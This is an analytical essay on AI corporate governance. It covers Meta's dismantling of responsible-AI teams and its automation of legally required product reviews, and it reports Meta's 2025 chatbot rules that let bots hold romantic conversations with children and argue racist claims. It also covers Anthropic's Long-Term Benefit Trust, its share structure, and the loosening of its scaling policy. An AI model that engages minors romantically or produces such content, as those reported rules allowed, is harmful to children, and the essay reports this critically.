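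Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's share price and profits were falling at the time and that it had begun to cut costs. Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield said that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, although Meta did not guarantee them new jobs. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* gives the company's reason, that issue-specific teams would work better than a single general one. This argument is sensible for known problems such as child safety, where specialists know more, but less convincing for problems that nobody has yet identified, which were a large part of the team's work.

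Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019. It looked for faults in how Meta built its AI, such as training data that was not diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Meta split up the team in November 2023, and the news came out on the same weekend as OpenAI's board crisis. Some members had already lost their jobs in layoffs earlier that year, as TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes. Most of those who remained moved to the group that Meta had formed in February to develop generative AI products, Verdict reported, and the others joined its AI infrastructure division.

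Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the former members would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company (IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*). They may well have done so, and people in the generative AI group could see its plans early. But like Microsoft's advisers inside product teams, they now worked for managers who wanted to release products. Carvill gave no numbers or dates, so outsiders could not tell whether Meta kept the promise.

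The closures show how easily Meta could remove this kind of check. They don't clearly show what happens when a team's oversight conflicts with the company's interests, because nothing in these reports suggests that Meta shut either team for opposing a particular product.

### The reviews that the law requires

Meta's product reviewers had more power than either team. They considered whether a planned change to one of the company's apps might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an investigation for the broadcaster NPR, Allyn and Bond (2025) found that people carried out almost all of these "privacy and integrity reviews". An update could not go out to users until the reviewers approved it.

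The privacy reviews have a legal basis. Facebook, as the company was then called, reached a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 over its handling of personal information. The FTC later accused it of breaking that settlement, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter terms. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) lays down a procedure:

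1. Before it introduces any new or modified product, the company must assess the risks to users' data and the safeguards against them.
2. It must record whether it approved the product, approved it on conditions or rejected it.
3. If the product poses a material risk, for instance because it is for minors or uses health data, the company must also write a fuller report. This has to list any known safeguards it chose not to adopt, with its reasons.
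4. Every quarter a compliance officer must send the reports and decisions to the chief executive and to an outside assessor.

The order also restricts Zuckerberg's power to override the process. The FTC must approve the assessor, who examines the privacy programme every two years for twenty years. The company can remove a compliance officer only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees. According to an FTC fact sheet, Zuckerberg controls neither the committee nor the assessor, and he must personally certify that the company is complying, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties.

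These requirements protect little besides users' data. The order uses "integrity" throughout to mean protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. It does not cover violent content and falsehoods, which Meta's integrity reviews deal with. The order also does not require the privacy reviews to be done by humans.

A legal requirement doesn't guarantee compliance, either. The FTC later proposed tightening the order, alleging that both before and after the new terms took effect in 2020, Meta had misled users about a limit on other companies' access to their data.

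### From reviewers to questionnaires

In the spring of 2025 Meta began to automate the reviews. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would identify the risks and set requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would usually decide whether to request a human review. EMARKETER cites an earlier report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

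Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued that AI was unsuited to reviewing product risks.

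Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still judge "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the decisions its systems made. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for a company that wanted both speed and quality, as long as people checked the systems.

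Much depends on what counts as low risk. The documents showed that Meta was considering automated reviews in areas as sensitive as AI safety and risks to young people. Automating some of these reviews could be reasonable, because many changes to a product for teenagers are trivial. A bigger problem is that the system relies on information from the product team. A team that is late with a launch has a reason to describe its project as routine, and one that hasn't thought of a risk won't report it. Human reviewers also depended on product teams for information, but they could ask questions that were not on the form.

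In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, mostly held by people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, wrote in a memo to staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". He also wrote that because of better technology "we don't need as many roles", as quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta cut 600 jobs in its AI division, Superintelligence Labs, in the same week (Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*), so it was not singling out its risk staff. But the memo is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

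Protti holds one of the posts that the FTC order protects from dismissal. The protection would have helped him if he had wanted to resist Zuckerberg over the reviews. It did not oblige him to keep the reviewers, and he seems to have believed in the change.

He made the case for it at more length in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). He wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that its experts used to spend hours collecting information before they could start one. AI now usually makes the first assessment, often while engineers are still writing the code. Experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or important cases, and fully manual review is "the fallback".

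Checking code as engineers write it helps because they can fix problems early, when changes are easier. A reviewer who first sees a product a week before its launch can often only delay it. Software may also apply a rule more consistently than hundreds of people would. Protti called the results clear, but he gave no figures for the risks the system missed or the products it stopped, so his account is better evidence of Meta's intentions than of how well the reviews work.

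### The chatbot rules of 2025

The human reviewers had not always been a reliable safeguard. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. Global News carried the investigation under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's body, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about real people if the stories included a disclaimer labelling them untrue.

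According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta already prohibited its chatbots from having such conversations with minors, but admitted it had enforced the ban inconsistently. Meta left in other passages that Reuters had questioned and declined to release the revised version.

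"Erroneous" is a weak explanation, because the document gave examples of what was acceptable and what was not, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. Still, several departments could have approved the rules without anyone there believing that a chatbot should flirt with a child. Few people read all of a 200-page document closely. The document also said it did not describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, so the rules marked the outer limit of what Meta would tolerate.

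Meta had long set such limits on what people post on Facebook and Instagram, and its staff may have carried the habit over to a product where it did not fit. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from the platform producing it.

Commercial pressure may also have contributed. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025) covered Reuters' findings, including a report that Zuckerberg had pushed for more engaging chatbots. Staff who knew he wanted this had a reason to set loose limits.

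At Google and Microsoft, the usual complaint was that managers had weakened or removed internal checks. Meta did have a check on its chatbots, but the staff involved, including lawyers and an ethicist, approved the harmful rules. Restoring the Responsible Innovation team or rehiring the reviewers would not necessarily have prevented this. The people involved would also have needed to ask whether Meta should offer such a chatbot to children at all, and to have enough authority to enforce their answer.

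The episode also matters for automated review. Meta's *Privacy progress update* explains that when a new product, such as certain AI features, falls outside the existing requirements, senior experts decide what to do, and Meta turns their decisions into requirements for later products. If the experts make a mistake like the one in the chatbot rules, the system will apply it to every later product.

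### What legislators and courts have done

The day after the Reuters investigation, Senator Josh Hawley ordered Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records for a congressional inquiry. Hawley (2025) complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that Meta had retreated "only after this alarming content came to light". Senator Ed Markey, who had warned Zuckerberg about chatbots and minors in 2023, again urged him to keep minors away from them. Reuters had also reported that a man with a cognitive impairment died while trying to meet a chatbot character he thought was real (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers.

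A New Mexico court later ordered Meta to restrict its chatbots. The state had sued the company in December 2023, before the chatbot rules became public, mainly over child sexual exploitation and addictive design on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million in total. Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*).

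Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury and ruled on 6 August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, and to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such exchanges with minors. The judge criticised Meta for expressing what he called "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use chatbots as instructed, after it had argued at length that they evade its age checks.

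The order protects only people in New Mexico and covers only Facebook and Instagram, although Meta's chatbots also run on WhatsApp. PBS noted that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures, and the company has said it will appeal. The judge refused to appoint an outside monitor because he found the state's proposal too vague. Instead, Meta must report to the court twice a year for five years, and the state can ask for penalties if the company does not comply.

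Three weeks later Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with 51 attorneys general, who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes default time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor who could take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The announcement mentions no terms on chatbots, and the settlement still needed court approval.

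Both cases faced the problem that restrictions on Meta would not bind its rivals. Biedscheid declined to restrict endless scrolling and autoplay videos, partly because he thought that doing so at Meta alone could damage the company unfairly and that the issue needed industry-wide legislation. The attorneys general tried to address the problem in the settlement, under which Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies accepted similar protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). About two months later, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for further protections (Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

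### Compulsory and voluntary checks compared

By late 2026 Protti's organisation for product risk and compliance had dozens of teams. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If its systems decided 90% of these, people would still have about 180 to judge, or eight or nine every working day. A board committee of independent directors meets at least once a quarter and hears about the outside assessor's work. Meta also treats privacy as a core part of its engineers' performance evaluations. This partly answers Krieger's criticism, but Meta does not explain how much weight privacy gets against a late launch.

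Meta has a separate policy for its most capable AI models, called the Frontier AI Framework, which it first published in February 2025. The policy covers catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and commits Meta to withhold or stop developing models that pose them. Meta's own managers judge whether a model poses such risks.

The legally required privacy review has lasted better than Meta's other internal checks. It continued through the cost-cutting of 2022 and the rush into generative AI, each of which led Meta to break up a voluntary team. The comparison is imperfect because the privacy review was always larger and closer to Meta's daily work, and Meta might have kept some version of it even without the order, to avoid lawsuits. But Zuckerberg could not have abolished it without breaking a federal order and exposing himself to penalties.

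The law did much less to preserve human judgement. Meta automated both the compulsory privacy reviews and the voluntary integrity reviews, and cut the staff of both. The order even gives Meta some support for this, since it requires the company to adjust its privacy programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". The assessor must examine whether a revised safeguard is effective, and those assessments could provide better evidence about the automated reviews than anything Meta has published.

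Under the 2025 plan, Meta's headquarters in Ireland kept control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, which Allyn and Bond suggest could partly shield users there from the changes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police harmful content and protect data. American law left Meta much freer to decide how, or whether, to review its products for harmful content.

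## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can override it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to bind itself without a federal order like Meta's. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and in 2023 it began to give the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to choose most of its directors. No reviewer at Google or Microsoft has had comparable power. But from the start, a large enough group of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and in November 2026 the company went public under a new charter that changed who holds the votes.

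### From trustees to directors

Anthropic explained its reasoning in 2023. Shareholders elect and remove a company's directors and have the sole right to sue them, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that form does not remove the incentive. Its answer was to create "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes for directors and no interest in the share price. The trust's influence reaches the company in four steps:

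1. The trustees choose one another. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a search that lasted a year, and since then the sitting trustees have appointed new ones. Each serves for one year at a time, with no limit on renewals.
2. The trust owns a special share, called Class T, which has no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder business. It carries the right to elect and remove certain directors.
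3. Those directors make up a majority of the board when the trust has filled all its seats.
4. The board selects and supervises the chief executive, who runs the company.

The trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, meaning they do not gain when Anthropic's shares rise. The first five included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Neil Buddy Shah, who led a global health charity and still chaired the trust in October 2026. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. It separately announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, in October. One of the five places was still empty when Anthropic issued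 its final prospectus, the document that describes the company to people buying its shares.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). None of the three recent appointees made a career in the technical study of AI risk, which partly supports his view. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors and decide whether to keep them, and a former judge or central banker may be better than a computer scientist at standing up to a chief executive.

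Anthropic phased in the trust's rights. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who designed the arrangement for the company, explained that the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised certain sums. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The slow start also gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes in an untried design.

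Trustees must involve the company when they choose their successors. In 2023 they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, they now have to give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Stock exchange rules would normally require such a committee to be independent of management, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's control over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. The trust's own power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that receives this notice. Advance notice gives the company time to argue against a candidate, though it does not let the company veto one.

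### The empty seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held them on 7 October, shortly before the share sale. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Holders of voting preferred stock, a class of shares that start-ups sell to investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By elimination, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, must also have been the trust's choice. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since May, when Jay Kreps resigned after two years on the board.

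The trust has the right to choose four of the board's seven directors, enough to outvote the other three. Until the trustees filled the vacant fourth seat, a disagreement between the two groups would have ended three against three. Under the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the chief executive decides such a tie unless he has a conflict of interest.

Critics have long complained about such delays. Narasimhan joined in April 2026, apparently giving the trust's directors a majority for the first time, and Kreps left the next month. The full majority lasted about five weeks, and the trustees had still not found a replacement more than four months later, when loops urged them to hurry. Anthropic can answer that it never promised a quick handover and that April 2026 was well within its four-year limit. That is a fair reply about when the trust acquired its rights, but it does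 not explain why the trustees were slow to use them. They may have been careful, since few people have the right experience, the time and no conflicting business interests. loops suggests that Kreps probably left over a conflict of interest.

Zinner reports that the final prospectus requires an additional approval for one of the four seats. If people outside the trust can reject a candidate for that seat, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

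### What the trustees cannot do

Anthropic can release a model without asking the trustees. According to the company's filing for its share sale, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal with extreme events. Its example was ensuring that the company's leaders had incentives to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first as a result.

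To stop Anthropic from releasing a model they believed was dangerous, the trustees would have to hear of the plan in time and then persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors disagreed, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The new directors would owe their duties to the company, not to the trust, and might reach the same view as the old ones. This could take weeks, and companies sometimes announce and release a model on the same day. The trust is much better suited to less urgent questions, such as whether the chief executive is the right person for the job.

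Two rights help the trustees learn of plans in time. They can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although the company may refuse to protect customers' confidences or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares.

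Accounts differ on whether the trustees can do more than receive the warning. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions. Morley and his colleagues, the lawyers who wrote the rules, mention only notice, and loops presumes that the trustees would have to act through their directors. The lawyers' account is probably the better guide to the 2023 design because they wrote it, though Anthropic may have added to it since.

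The trustees also answer to very few people. A court can hold them to the trust's purpose, but Morley and colleagues name only Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough as parties who may bring a case. They do not name members of the public, for whose benefit the trust exists. If the trustees became too lenient, the only parties with the right to sue would be those the trustees were supposed to restrain.

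### The failsafe of 2023

Morley, Berger and Simmerman described three ways to amend the trust or its powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders (some proportion well above half) could make a change without the trustees.

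Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". The proportion of shareholders required to use it would rise as the trust's powers grew. Anthropic said it wanted the trust to survive attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but that nobody is likely to get such an unusual structure right the first time. The worry behind a failsafe is reasonable, because trustees who choose one another could become incompetent or eccentric, and a company with no remedy would be stuck with them. Jesse Fried, who made the comparison with Ben & Jerry's, complained to Fortune (2026) that the ice cream maker's directors "couldn't easily be removed" whatever harm they did to Unilever.

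Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large a shareholder vote was needed to amend the trust's rights. The figures come from the company's certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with Delaware. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* cites an older version of the certificate, in entries that a language model checked against the text, so the details need some caution. At first, an amendment required either shareholders with 75% of the voting power or majorities of both the founders' shares and the preferred stock. The general threshold rose to 85% one year after the last of the trust's rights had phased in. From then on, a separate option required, among other things, the consent of 75% of the founders' voting shares. The entries give both November 2024 and November 2025 as the date of the change.

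The 75% excluded some shares, including the trust's own and the non-voting preferred stock, so a company that had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without receiving votes could not use that investment to abolish the trust.

### Could the trust do anything shareholders disliked?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit when the two conflicted. Yet shareholders could apparently overrule the trust, rewrite its terms or abolish it, and Anthropic had not published the details. He concluded that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed.

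This point about the burden of proof was hard to answer, because a company that asks people to rely on a check should tell them how it can be removed. Anthropic in effect repeated its 2023 answer, that the trust was an experiment and that only a "sufficiently large" majority could override it. That was true but incomplete, since "sufficiently large" could have meant two-thirds or nine-tenths.

The figures in the certificate weaken the claim that the trust had no power at all. With a threshold of 85%, any group with a little over 15% of the votes can protect the trust by refusing to join the others. Investors who only wanted faster profits would have needed support from many people with other priorities. But the trustees would also have known that the founders, staff and investors could remove them if they all agreed. This might have made them reluctant to make a very unpopular decision, which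 they would be most likely to face in a crisis.

Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust by early October 2026. loops noted that the charter also referred to an unpublished Voting Agreement, which might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

The September charter also made the override harder to find. It allowed the trust's special share to be turned into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops found no provision in the charter for overriding the trustees and presumed that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement. If so, Anthropic had moved the most important limit on the trust out of the charter, which anyone can get from Delaware.

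### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had already reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy. The arrangement goes well beyond a simple dual-class structure, because the classes differ in what their holders vote on as well as in how many votes they have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets them out as follows:

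| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
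| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' company has a single Class F share, whose votes grow with the number of other shares. The Class F share would cast about 1.004 billion votes if there were a billion Class A shares, and about 2.008 billion if Anthropic then sold another billion. The founders can therefore sell most of their stock, or let Anthropic issue much more, without losing their majority. An investor who bought a tenth of all the Class A shares would have just under 5% of the general vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

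The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%, so while all seven remain, four of them can decide for the whole group. If they cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, which would give the decision to investors, whose influence the structure otherwise limits.

The founders have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder business, which gives them direct control of the three of seven board seats filled by general vote. The trust keeps its right to elect the other four directors, and the founders cannot use their majority to take those seats.

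Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November, one day after trading began. Investors paid $83 a share, about $93.5 billion in total. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale. The structure proposed in the October filing is now in force at a company with public shareholders.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them and the Class F share are gone, the board will split into three groups, each serving three years, so that shareholders can replace only about a third of it at a time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. Anthropic has also provided for the Class T share passing to someone not bound by its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, KSL reports, though there might be nobody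 left with a reason to insist on it.

### Who must agree to remove the trust

An example with round numbers shows how the override has changed. Suppose that under the older charter the founders had 20 of every 100 votes that counted, employees had 20 and outside investors had 60. While the general threshold was 75%, the investors and founders could together have removed the trust with 80 votes, even if every employee objected. At 85% those 80 votes were no longer enough, and they would have needed at least a quarter of the employees' votes as well. The investors could not have done it alone at either threshold, and the trustees had no say. (The alternative routes might have required fewer votes in total, but they too needed the founders' support.)

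Mowshowitz, who examined the October filing in detail, concludes that after the offering the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would vote through Class E shares, which exist for decisions of this kind and carry votes only on certain protections in the charter. On his reading, the founders and employees would not need the public shareholders' consent. The public shareholders could not remove the trust by themselves, because the founders outvote them, and the business partners who hold Class N shares have no vote.

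Suppose next that the trust's four directors dismiss Dario Amodei because they think he is about to release an unsafe model, and five of the seven founders take his side, which is enough to cast the Class F vote. If the founders also win over the employees, they can overrule the trust and reinstate him, since they already control the election of the other three directors. If the employees refuse, the trust remains in place and he stays dismissed.

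This is very close to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, except that Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in the contest. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation, and it lets people who disagree with the founders say so without losing their jobs. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they care about AI safety, so they may defend the trust against founders who have changed their minds.

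But the employees have their own interests at stake. Most presumably own ordinary shares, whose price they can now look up every day, and they could lose a large part of their savings if the board stopped a major product. They also work for the founders. A safeguard that depends on them behaving differently from OpenAI's staff has some value, but it is weaker than one that depends on outsiders.

The new rule protects the trust from some threats better than the old one did. Investors, including those who bought Anthropic's shares in November, now have much less influence over it, and a hostile shareholder could not buy enough stock to remove it. The founders, who created the trust, cannot remove it on their own, but it is still vulnerable to them.

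### Pressure from suppliers

Anthropic has kept its largest business partners, Amazon and Google, out of shareholder votes. Zinner puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6% and 13.4% respectively, excluding some extra shares. Both hold Class N shares, which don't carry ordinary votes. With ordinary votes, the two companies would have had substantial influence in any contest over the trust.

They have other means of influence, as Microsoft had at OpenAI. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and related buildings and equipment. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Several of its suppliers also lend to it or invest in it, and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on the money and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google, for instance, can tie some of its funding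 to revenue targets, according to Rijo.

None of this gives a supplier the right to direct the trustees, and Zinner notes that such contracts are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company also has several suppliers, whereas OpenAI depended on one, and the roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from the share sales should cover its bills for some time. The spending matters more for its effect on the board's decisions. Directors who delayed an important model would give up revenue the company needs to meet its commitments, and they would know this without being told.

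### The trust in a dispute

As far as is publicly known, the trust has never removed a director, used its powers to overrule Anthropic's managers, or been overruled itself. Its visible work has been appointing directors and trustees. It also advises the company, and trustees may have changed decisions in private conversations.

Among the directors the trust chose, Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's committee on safety and risk. These posts put them in a good position to hear about a dangerous product, but are little indication of how they would vote if stopping it were expensive, since all three come from business or government and none has publicly faced that decision at Anthropic.

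Some of the company's most expensive decisions do not test the trust either. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, its managers wanted to refuse, so the trustees did not have to restrain them. The trust would be tested only if the founders wanted to go ahead with something, or to loosen a safety policy, and the trust's directors said no.

The trustees could use the company's annual report on its mission to tell the public that they disagreed with the board, without removing anyone. They would lose some goodwill inside the company, but no shareholder would have to approve it. In the foreword to the first edition (Anthropic, 2026), Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with about two pages of commentary by the trust, after the company's assessment of itself.

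## How Anthropic's safety commitments have held up in practice

Anthropic's trustees have not yet had to use their powers against the company in public, but several of the company's promises have become hard for its managers to keep. Most of these are in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks that Anthropic published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026. In February 2026, the company withdrew its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The same month, it refused a Pentagon demand that its main competitors accepted.

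### Safeguards tied to capabilities

Anthropic originally planned to decide in advance what safeguards a model with certain dangerous capabilities would need. It named these capabilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tested its models for them at set intervals. A model with such a capability needed a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to wait. In the 2023 text, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

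The policy had a visible effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not shown that it did. The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes refuse harmless questions, so Anthropic gave up something to keep its word, though probably not very much.

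Eight days before that release, Anthropic had made ASL-3 easier to meet by deciding that its security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, and the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. This argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before having to meet the standard.

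### Eight revisions

The table compares the May 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.4, and adds changes from Anthropic's changelog.

| Version | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every three months | Every six months | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Nor any other sophisticated insiders | Looser |
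| 3.0, February 2026 | No deployment past a threshold without the "Required Safeguards" | Of the safeguards it recommends for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Much looser |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No explicit mention of pausing in other cases | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | Clearer, but not binding |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic chose outside reviewers itself | It needs the trust's approval | Tighter |
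| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons: AI that can "significantly help threat actors" | AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | "At least 200" employees see them | Looser |

The change in version 3.3 is hard to classify. An AI system now has to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists to cross the threshold, which is a higher bar. But the weapon now only has to be about as bad as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

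Anthropic loosened some of its commitments after lapses that it reported itself. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Few companies publish delays that short, and outsiders would probably not have discovered this one. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

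### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with two lists: what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set of things it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

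Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

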